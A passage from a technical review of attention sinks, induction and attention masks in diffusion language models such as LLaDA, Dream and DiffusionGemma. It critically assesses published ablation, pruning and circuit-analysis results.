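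Attention to mask tokens doesn't always indicate a sink, either. In *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse*, Hong, Yoon and Hwang (2026) found that in diffusion models that describe images, mask tokens received about as much total attention as image tokens, although mask tokens carry no content. They attribute this to RoPE, which favours nearby tokens, since the tokens near a mask token are often other mask tokens. Each mask token would then attend to its neighbours, whereas a sink attracts attention from the whole sequence.

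### How much the sinks move

In LLaDA, a sink often stays in one place for several denoising steps and then disappears. Rulli and colleagues call this a moving sink. In their most extreme example, a sink was present at step 96 and gone at step 97. The largest sink in the LLaDA head they tracked moved to the right during generation, and the one in Dream moved to the left.

The sinks in LLaDA probably move to the right because they follow the order of generation. Rulli and colleagues had the model generate 32-token blocks from left to right. According to *Reviser* (2026), LLaDA's released code runs attention over the whole sequence in this mode, and the blocks only determine which blanks the model may fill. Attention therefore stays bidirectional while the boundary between finished text and blanks moves to the right.

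Dream's sinks often start at the rightmost mask token and shift left as the model fills in the text. A head that always attended to the rightmost remaining mask token would produce this pattern, so the sink could change position while its role stayed the same. Rulli and colleagues suggest that Dream relies on position because its weights came from an autoregressive model. That doesn't explain why the sinks start on the right, since an autoregressive model's sink is usually at the beginning of the text.

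MMaDA is the most informative of the three models about the causal mask. Its attention is bidirectional, like LLaDA's, but most of its layers had no clear sink, and the sinks it did have were mostly static. A third of them were on three tokens of the chat template, which wraps every prompt in the same markers. Template tokens keep their positions during generation and are never blank. Removing the causal mask thus allows a sink to move but doesn't force it to, especially if the input contains fixed tokens that can act as sinks.

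Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, tried to measure how much sinks move. They computed the average position of the sinks at each step, weighted by the attention each sink received, and then took the variance of this average over the generation. The variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

This measure can overstate movement. Suppose two sinks stay at positions 5 and 205. The average position is 55 when the first gets three quarters of their combined attention, and 155 when the second does. The causal mask also partly explains the near-zero variance of the autoregressive models, because it prevents new tokens from changing the vectors of old ones. The average position drifted towards later tokens in the diffusion models, while Rulli and colleagues saw Dream's sinks move towards earlier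 ones. The two results may differ because Myrzakhan and colleagues combined all heads and layers, while Rulli and colleagues looked at individual heads.

*Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) finds that, in the final layer of both LLaDA and Dream, the tokens that receive the most attention stay much the same from one denoising step to the next. Whether sinks move therefore depends on the layer, the head and the model. It may also depend on scale. These studies cover models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion in *LLaDA2.0*.

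Myrzakhan and colleagues used the instability of sinks to choose which weights to prune, or set to zero, to reduce the compute a model needs. A common pruning method, Wanda, keeps weights that are large and receive large inputs. Their version reduces the influence of the sink tokens when it measures those inputs. With half of LLaDA's weights removed, this raised Wanda's average score on eight benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.2, compared with 57.9 for the full model. Applying the same idea to another method, SparseGPT, left the score at about 52.3. The small gain with Wanda is weak evidence that sinks are dispensable, because the method removes weights and leaves every token in place. They also didn't test the method on autoregressive models, so the benefit may not be specific to moving sinks.

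### What happens when the sinks are removed

The causal models that Xiao and colleagues tested broke down when they lost their opening tokens. Rulli and colleagues ran a similar test on diffusion models. For every head and layer, they identified the strongest sinks at one denoising step and prevented all tokens from attending to them at the next. The table shows the share of GSM8K school mathematics problems answered correctly. The standard error is about 0.01 in nearly all cases.

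| Sinks removed | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

On HumanEval, a programming test, Llama fell from 0.66 to zero with one sink removed, and none of the diffusion models got measurably worse.

The contrast is large, but Rulli and colleagues' summary of it is too favourable. They write that removing one sink lowers every diffusion model's performance by less than 1%, but Dream lost three percentage points on GSM8K. They also say that removing ten sinks mostly harms MMaDA, although LLaDA lost 21 points and MMaDA 17. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, repeats that removing sinks from diffusion models causes only minor degradation. That is true for LLaDA when one or five sinks are removed, but not when ten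 are.

Rulli and colleagues also chose sinks differently in the two kinds of model, using the attention a token received from the whole sequence in the diffusion models but only from the last token in Llama. In the diffusion models, they always used attention from the previous step, so if a sink had since moved, the intervention removed a token that no longer mattered much and left the new sink in place.

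Removing one sink is also a much bigger change for Llama than for LLaDA. If a sink receives a share $a$ of a head's attention, removing it multiplies all the other weights by $1/(1-a)$. Removing a sink with 90% of the attention therefore makes the other weights ten times as large, while removing one with 10% increases them by a ninth. Llama's first token often takes most of a head's attention, while LLaDA spreads its attention over several weaker sinks, at least in its shallower layers. A fairer test would remove the same share of attention from both models. It would also need a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen tokens, because losing ten tokens might hurt LLaDA even if they aren't sinks.

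Rulli and colleagues attribute the robustness to two features of diffusion models. Bidirectional attention gives every token access to the full context, so information has other routes. The model also keeps only its most confident predictions at each step, so it can postpone the tokens that the missing sink affects most. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. The second also has a weakness. Rulli and colleagues remove sinks at every step, so the model must still predict a postponed token without them, although by then the token has more finished text around it.

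One could test the second explanation by measuring LLaDA's loss on hidden tokens in a single pass, with and without its sinks. This involves no decoding, so confidence can't help. For the first explanation, WeDLM would be a useful control because it fills in blanks under a causal mask. If it collapsed without its sink, that would show that diffusion-style generation isn't enough to protect a model.

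LLaDA might also be more redundant than Llama. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) finds that LLaDA keeps 83 to 97% of its performance on four benchmarks when it skips six of its layers. Dream keeps only 8 to 25%, and the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B does even worse. But if this redundancy protected models against losing their sinks, LLaDA should have done better than Dream after losing ten sinks, and it did worse. LLaDA also isn't robust to every intervention. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identifies one activation channel with extremely large values, and removing that channel alone causes the model to collapse.

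Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 provide some evidence on confidence-based decoding because they don't use it. They start from noise and refine the whole image at every step. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, removed the most attended token of each head in one of Stable Diffusion 3's middle layers. Over 553 prompts, the score for how well an image matched its prompt changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). Removing the most attended tokens in three layers had no clear effect either.

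The sinks do influence which image the model produces, though they matter little for whether it fits the prompt. In a related test, removing one sink changed the images about six times as much as removing one random token, by a standard measure of perceptual difference. Removing ten or more sinks also reduced a predicted human-preference score more than removing the same number of random tokens did.

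So a diffusion model can tolerate the loss of a sink without choosing its most confident predictions. The comparison with LLaDA is loose, however. Wu and Summa changed at most three layers, and even in the middle layer the strongest sink received only about 9.5% of the attention on average. Over 99.9% of the sinks were text-prompt tokens, which stay fixed while the image changes, and the sinks were almost never at the start of the sequence. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) argues that template tokens in another image generator, Qwen-Image, store meaning. If so, those tokens are more like Darcet and colleagues' background patches than like BERT's separators.

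### Attention floating and retrieved text

*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* uses the term "attention floating" for sinks that change position between layers and denoising steps. In one example from LLaDA's first layer, the most attended position moved from about 17 to 34 after step 14 and to 46 after step 26. The paper also found that the BOS token alone received a very large share of attention in most layers of Llama and Qwen. In LLaDA and Dream, all the sinks in a layer together received a smaller share, even when there were several.

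The paper also examines how a token becomes a sink. The score between a query and a key is

$$q \cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\theta .$$

For a given query, $\lVert q\rVert$ is the same for every key, so the scores differ only because of the keys' lengths and directions. In LLaDA's middle layers, the sinks' keys were both longer than other tokens' keys and better aligned with the query. After about layer 20, the sinks' keys were shorter than the others, and their high scores came only from their direction. Gu and colleagues found that the high scores of sinks in causal models also come mainly from direction. LLaDA's deep layers thus seem to use much the same geometry as causal models, but with different tokens as sinks.

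The paper's main claim is that floating attention helps diffusion models use information in the prompt. The evidence is the larger gain from retrieved passages, mentioned earlier. The table gives average scores on five question-answering datasets.

| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 28.1 | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| Dream | 26.2 | 39.4 | 13.2 |
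| LLaDA | 22.5 | 48.2 | 25.7 |

LLaDA's low starting score can't be the whole explanation, because with the passages it also finished more than ten points ahead of both autoregressive models. But the models differ in training data, objective, decoding and attention, and nobody changed the attention pattern while holding the rest constant. Dream and Qwen are the closest pair, since Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B (*FreeAct*, 2026). Their gains differ by only 3.6 points, while the gains of LLaDA and Dream, which both have floating attention, differ by 12.5. Something other than floating attention must account for most of LLaDA's advantage.

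When the relevant passage moved to another place in the prompt, the peak in the paper's maps of attention flow moved with it in LLaDA and Dream but stayed on BOS in Llama and Qwen. These maps leave out the value vectors. BOS usually has a small value vector, so a head can put most of its attention there and still get nearly all of its output from the relevant passage. A peak on BOS therefore doesn't show that an autoregressive model ignores the passage.

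### An added token that attends only to itself

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, regard moving sinks as a defect. They measured the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 ordinary tokens. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. These sinks therefore contribute little to a head's output, as sinks do in causal models. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model needs sinks to limit mixing, but that their unpredictable positions make generation less stable.

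Their remedy, published in January 2026, is to add one learnable token to every sequence during training and generation. They set the scores between its query and all the other tokens' keys to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero. The added token can therefore attend only to itself, like the first token under a causal mask, so its vector stays the same through all the denoising steps. It also has the unmixed attention output that triggers the position-zero circuit in causal models. All the other tokens can attend to it and keep full bidirectional attention among themselves.

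Zhang and colleagues compared the added token with ordinary training and with the output gate that Qiu and colleagues used to remove sinks from causal models. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks. The smaller Qwen-based models were trained on 30 billion tokens and the others on 100 billion.

| Model | Ordinary | Added sink token | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 weights | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
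| 1.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 weights | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The added token helped in all three settings, though not on every benchmark. In the model trained from scratch, the score for predicting the last word of a passage rose from 29.3 to 47.2, while the score on a set of hard science questions fell from 25.1 to 22.4. The larger model gained only 1.5 points on average, but it also trained on more text than the smaller Qwen-based one, so either its size or the extra text could explain the smaller gain. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, and they tested no larger models.

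They tried several variants on the smaller Qwen-based model. These averages cover five of the benchmarks.

| Variant | Average |
|---|---|
| No added token | 38.7 |
| One token at the front | 46.8 |
| One token at the end | 46.6 |
| One token at the front, value vectors fixed at zero | 46.9 |
| Two tokens | 46.5 |
| Four tokens | 46.2 |

The token works equally well at the end of the sequence, where no other token could attend to it under a causal mask. A sink in a bidirectional model can evidently be useful at any position.

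The most revealing variant gives the token a zero value vector, so it adds nothing to a head's output and affects only the softmax denominator. The weights on the ordinary tokens then sum to less than 1, as in SoftMax-off-by-one. Gu and colleagues got the same effect in causal models with an extra key whose value was zero, and the sinks on the first token disappeared. Zhang and colleagues extended part of this result to bidirectional attention, where relaxing the normalization clearly improved performance. They also found that the learnable version of the token attracted a large share of the attention in the middle layers. But they didn't count the sinks that remained on ordinary tokens, so it is unclear whether the moving sinks disappeared, as most of them should have if softmax creates them.

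The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that floating attention helps a model use its context. If it did, giving the model a fixed sink should have hurt reading comprehension, but scores on RACE, a reading comprehension test, changed by +2.5, −0.2 and +1.0 points in the three settings. However, RACE is only one test, and the models are far smaller than LLaDA. Measuring the gain from retrieved passages with and without the added token would test the claim directly.

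It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from isolating the token, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version in which the added token could attend to the rest of the text. BERT's separators could do so, but still attended almost entirely to themselves and each other. If an unmasked token in a diffusion model learned the same pattern and worked equally well, the special mask would be unnecessary. If it worked less well, that would be good evidence that a sink benefits from the isolation that a causal mask automatically gives the first token.

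## Diffusion models converted from causal models or partly causal

Diffusion language models are defined by how they generate text, not by which tokens can attend to which. Many recent ones began as autoregressive models, and some still apply a causal mask to part of the text, so findings about LLaDA may not apply to them.

### Three kinds of mask

LLaDA-8B, the simplest case, was trained from scratch. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) notes that it has no causal mask.

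Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B also have bidirectional attention, but their weights come from causal models (Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B). According to Bie and colleagues, the developers of both models relaxed the causal mask gradually during conversion, while those of a third model, RND1, removed it at once. Dream's training kept the autoregressive shift. *Dream 7B* (2025) explains that the original model's vector at each position already holds the information for predicting the next token, so keeping the shift changes these vectors less. *MDPO* (2025) puts Dream's diffusion training at 580 billion tokens, far fewer than the 18 trillion for Qwen2.5's original training.

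A block-wise mask lies between causal and bidirectional attention. It divides the text into blocks of equal size, and each token can attend to its own block and to all earlier ones. With two blocks of two tokens, the mask looks like this:

| Attending token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (block 1) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Token 2 (block 1) | yes | yes | no | no |
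| Token 3 (block 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Token 4 (block 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A block size of 1 gives the ordinary causal mask, and a block as long as the text gives bidirectional attention. Later blocks can't change the vectors of a finished block, which makes KV caching possible again.

### Position under a block-wise mask

Tokens 1 and 2 have identical rows and identical columns in the table, so swapping them leaves the mask unchanged. The symmetry argument for bidirectional attention therefore applies within each block. Without a positional encoding, a model can't distinguish *dog bites | man .* from *bites dog | man .*, where the bar separates the blocks. Swapping tokens 1 and 3 changes which tokens can attend to which, so the model can learn which block comes first.

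The counting head gives the same result. If the BOS token is in the first block, the head's outputs at the four positions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With blocks of $B$ tokens, the output is $1/(bB)$ everywhere in block $b$. In a text of 1,024 tokens with blocks of 32, the model can use the attention mask to tell which of the 32 blocks a token is in, but not where in the block it is. Without a positional encoding, two mask tokens in the same block would therefore get identical predictions.

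Training uses a more complicated mask, because the model must predict a damaged block from intact earlier ones. Bie and colleagues give the model each text twice, once damaged and once intact, and apply these rules:

| Attending block | Damaged 1 | Damaged 2 | Intact 1 | Intact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| Damaged 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Intact 1 | no | no | yes | no |
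| Intact 2 | no | no | yes | yes |

Damaged block 2 can attend to the intact version of block 1 but not to its own intact version, which would reveal the answers.

### Masks in current systems

The LLaDA 2 models have a different mask from LLaDA-8B despite the shared name. Bie and colleagues made LLaDA2.0 from the autoregressive Ling 2.0 models. They treated these as having a block size of 1 and raised it in stages to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096, which covered the whole training sequence. After long fully bidirectional training, they reduced the block size again, to 32 in the released models. LLaDA2.0 has trained under causal, block-wise and fully bidirectional masks, and it generates text under the block-wise one.

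Its successor, introduced in *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), can also revise tokens it has already filled in. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes the model's attention as bidirectional within a block and causal across blocks, typically with 32 tokens per block. *Don't Commit Alone* (2026) gives the same description and adds that the model uses this structure in both training and generation.

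DiffusionGemma combines causal and bidirectional attention differently. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model processes the prompt with a causal mask, then fills a block of 256 tokens in which every token can attend to the whole block and all earlier text. It then processes the finished block again with a causal mask and stores the resulting keys and values. The model uses the same weights for both kinds of attention, as Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* also describes. Only the block in progress has bidirectional attention, so finished text keeps an ordinary causal mask, which can reveal the order of individual tokens. DiffusionGemma also hides tokens by replacing them with random words instead of mask tokens, so it isn't a masked diffusion model like the others.

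It's unclear which attention masks Mercury and Gemini Diffusion use. Google DeepMind describes both models as available only through proprietary APIs, so outside researchers can't examine their attention. The DiffusionGemma team had worked out block-by-block generation in an unpublished manuscript from June 2023, but Gemini Diffusion may not use it.

*Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (Hou and Kwok, 2026) studies two more block-wise models, SDAR and Fast-dLLM v2. Fast-dLLM v2 was converted from Qwen2.5-7B with only 1 billion tokens of training.

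| Model | Starting weights | Mask during generation | Block size in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | none | bidirectional | – |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | bidirectional | – |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | bidirectional | – |
| SDAR-8B | Qwen3 | block-wise | 32 |
| LLaDA2.0 | Ling 2.0 | block-wise | 32 |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 | causal for the prompt and finished text, bidirectional in the current block | 256 |
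| Mercury, Gemini Diffusion | unclear | unclear | unclear |

### Filling in blocks with full attention

LLaDA-8B can also write its answer block by block, but it doesn't have a block-wise mask. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning*, call both block-by-block decoding and models with a block-wise mask "semi-AR" and argue that both give up bidirectionality. This is true of the order of generation, since the model has to fill the blocks from left to right even if the useful context is on the right. But LLaDA-8B can still attend to that context. If a user supplies the end of a sentence and leaves a gap before it, LLaDA-8B can use the ending to fill the gap, whereas a model with a block-wise mask can't if the ending is in a later block.

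Hou and Kwok draw the same distinction based on how the models are trained. A block diffusion model learns to predict each block from unmasked earlier text, without any text after the block. LLaDA learned from text with tokens masked at any position. One can tell the two apart by changing a token in the last block, which can change the first block's vectors in LLaDA-8B but not in a model with a block-wise attention mask.

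### Circuits before and after conversion

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether converted models keep the circuits of the causal models they came from. They compared Dream with Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B on four tasks:

- In indirect object identification, the model completes a text such as *Anna and Tom went out. Anna gave a book to* with the name *Tom*.
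- In greater-than, it continues a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt.
- In Countdown, it combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target.
- In semantic infilling, it restores a missing phrase from the text on both sides.

Kong and colleagues call the first two tasks prefix-dominant and the other two global. They based this on how uncertain Dream was about a target token $x_t$ when it had only the text before it, compared with all the other text:

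$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t}).$$

A task counts as global if the difference is positive. LLaDA sorted the four tasks in the same way.

For each task and pair of models, the comparison used 500 examples that both models solve. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients then estimated how much each connection between two components (attention heads or feed-forward layers) contributes to the change in output when a decisive detail of the prompt changes. This method uses gradients instead of removing connections one at a time. Each model's circuit consists of the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, so $s$ shared connections give an overlap of $s/(2000-s)$. A circuit's depth is its average layer, weighted by attribution.

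| Task | Pair | Overlap | Shared connections (approx.) | Depth before conversion | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
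| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the inherited circuits on prefix-dominant tasks and reorganizes them on global ones. The overlaps support this only weakly. On indirect object identification, conversion changed at least two thirds of the top connections in both pairs. In the Qwen/Dream pair, it kept slightly more connections on semantic infilling than on indirect object identification, although the confidence intervals overlap. The difference is much larger for the 100 most important components, where the overlap was 0.429 for semantic infilling and 0.105 for indirect object identification.

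The overlap also depends on how the prompt changes. When Kong and colleagues swapped the roles of the two names, a harder contrast, the overlap on indirect object identification rose to 0.390, an increase larger than the difference between most of the tasks.

An ablation gives better evidence of preservation. On indirect object identification, removing the connections that both models share cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared connections left it at 92.4%. The shared connections clearly matter, but they may also have had higher attribution than the random ones, so a stricter control would match the two groups on attribution. Running the test on semantic infilling would show whether shared connections matter equally on a global task.

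The two groups of tasks differ more clearly in the depth of their circuits. The circuits moved 9 to 12 layers earlier on the global tasks and 2 to 3 layers later on indirect object identification. Greater-than is in between, with circuits that moved 4.3 and 5.6 layers earlier, so even a prefix-dominant task can change considerably.

A check by Kong and colleagues casts doubt on this pattern. When they varied the number of denoising steps, the depth for semantic infilling was 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. The autoregressive depth of 13.7 matches the Qwen/Dream pair, for which the main analysis used three steps and found a depth of 3.8. So with two or four steps, the circuit moved only about 3 layers, less than it did for greater-than. There is no obvious reason why three steps would give such a different result. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, Countdown is the only task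 with a consistently large shift.

An ablation supports the view that early layers are important for Countdown. Disabling selected components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while the control ablations left it at 89.4%. The starting accuracy is puzzling, since Dream solved only 47.7% of the full Countdown set and DiffuLLaMA 32.2%. The same ablation wasn't run on the original autoregressive model, so the result doesn't show that conversion made these layers important.

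Countdown is also weak evidence about the causal mask, because the target and the numbers come before the answer and a causal model can attend to everything it needs. The task is hard because the parts of the answer must fit together, and a diffusion model can work on them in any order. Semantic infilling is more relevant because its useful context is on the right. In any case, Kong and colleagues stress that conversion changes the objective, the training data and the way the model receives its input at the same time. A useful control would be to train Qwen2.5 further on Dream's data with next-token prediction and measure how much its circuits change.

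### What causal training can leave behind

Dream and LLaDA both have bidirectional attention, so differences between them can't come from the final mask. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* finds that Dream's token vectors have a strong recency bias in all layers, with nearly the same profile as Qwen2.5's, while LLaDA's have very little recency bias. *MDPO* reports a similar difference in predictions, with Dream more confident about earlier blanks and LLaDA more confident about blanks near either end. Both results suggest that some left-to-right structure survives the removal of the mask.

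Hou and Kwok found a left-to-right preference in SDAR, a block-wise model converted from a causal one. They had SDAR and LLaDA-8B solve programming problems in blocks of 32 tokens, filling in the blank with the highest-confidence prediction at each step. On average, 39% of SDAR's choices were the exact blank that strict left-to-right order would require, compared with 27% of LLaDA's. When strict left-to-right order was forced, SDAR scored 1.9 points higher than with the best flexible method, while LLaDA scored 4.2 points below its best score.

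They suggest two causes, the autoregressive starting weights and the block-wise training. If a block has $B$ tokens and training hides a random share of them, the chance that exactly the first $k$ are visible is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^k\, t^{B-k}\, dt = \frac{1}{(B+1)\binom{B}{k}} .$$

For $B = 32$ this is 0.03 at the start of a block, but only about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ at $k = 15$. Strict left-to-right contexts are therefore almost absent from the middle of a block in training too. Hou and Kwok's other measure, which I find more persuasive, is the share of other positions that are in the state left-to-right generation would require, which is visible if they come before the blank and hidden if they come after it. The expected share is 50% for LLaDA at any position. Under block-wise training it rises from 50% in the first block to 75% in the second and 95% in the tenth, because all the earlier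 blocks are visible. SDAR and LLaDA differ in their starting weights as well as in block-wise training, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

Dream may also have inherited its position-driven sinks from the causal model it was converted from, as Rulli and colleagues suggest. The shift, by which position $i$ predicts token $i+1$, could explain why these sinks often start at the rightmost mask token. That token is followed by either a known token or nothing, so its output is never needed for a prediction, whereas in LLaDA every mask token's output is needed to predict its own replacement. This might make the rightmost mask token a convenient place for a sink in Dream. The explanation is speculative, but one could test it by checking whether Dream's sinks also favour other mask tokens followed by a visible token. Training a model from scratch with Dream's shift would then show whether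 the shift alone produces the pattern or whether the inherited weights are necessary.

Of these models, DiffusionGemma has kept the most causal ability. Its weights still work in the original Gemma 4 architecture with ordinary next-token generation, and they score between DiffusionGemma's diffusion mode and the original Gemma 4. This ability is not purely inherited, because DiffusionGemma still processes its prompt and finished text causally, so conversion kept using that mode. Dream's conversion removed the causal mask, so its remaining left-to-right tendencies are better evidence of inheritance.

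### Sinks and induction under block-wise masks

No published studies appear to examine attention sinks or induction heads under a block-wise mask. Catruna and Radoi found induction in small diffusion models, but those models had fully bidirectional attention. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), an early interpretability study of that model, instead examines whether people can interpret the information that passes from one denoising step to the next.

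The nearest evidence on sinks comes from work on saving memory. In *Mask-Guided KV Cache Eviction in Block Diffusion Language Models*, Molodtsov, Alimaskina and colleagues (2026) delete stored keys and values from three block-wise models, including LLaDA2.0-mini. They always keep the first four positions, assuming these act as sinks. They gave the competing deletion methods the same protection, so the results don't show whether it is necessary. Repeating the runs without this protection would be an easy test. If the models collapsed as Llama-2 did without its opening tokens, they would probably have a sink there.

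Molodtsov and colleagues also measured how long a selection of earlier tokens stays useful. At the eighth denoising step of a block, the tokens selected at the start of that block still covered 97.75% of the attention to earlier text, against 98.50% for a fresh selection. One block later, the old selection covered 74.69%, partly because there was new text to attend to. Attention to finished text seems fairly stable while the model fills in a block, so sinks outside the current block may move less than in LLaDA-8B.

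In LLaDA2.0, every later token can attend to the first block, but tokens in the first block can't attend to later blocks. A sink could therefore form in the first block, which has the same position that the first token has under a causal mask. But the first token attends to the rest of its block, so the mask doesn't give it the unmixed attention output that triggers the position-zero circuit in Llama. DiffusionGemma processes the prompt causally, so its first token still attends only to itself. If Gemma 4 has a position-zero sink, DiffusionGemma probably keeps it, because the first token is masked in the same way.

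Induction should also depend on which tokens can attend to each other. In LLaDA2.0, a blank could copy from any earlier block, but from later text only within its own block. A next-token head could still help find the source unless the source is the last token of its block, because that token can't attend to the one after it. With blocks of 32, this affects one token in 32. In DiffusionGemma, no token in the finished text can attend to the token on its right, so a next-token head couldn't help find a source there. The model would have to match on the left-hand context or use another circuit.

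Testing these predictions on small models would take little compute. Training Catruna and Radoi's diffusion models with block sizes of 1, 32 and 512 would vary the mask from causal to fully bidirectional while keeping the same hidden-token objective. The model with a block size of 1 would combine a causal mask with hidden-token prediction, which no model in their comparison does. It would also avoid the information collapse that makes such models hard to train, because the text before each blank is always intact. The amount of intact text would still vary with the block size, so the test should score all the models on blanks with the same visible neighbours.
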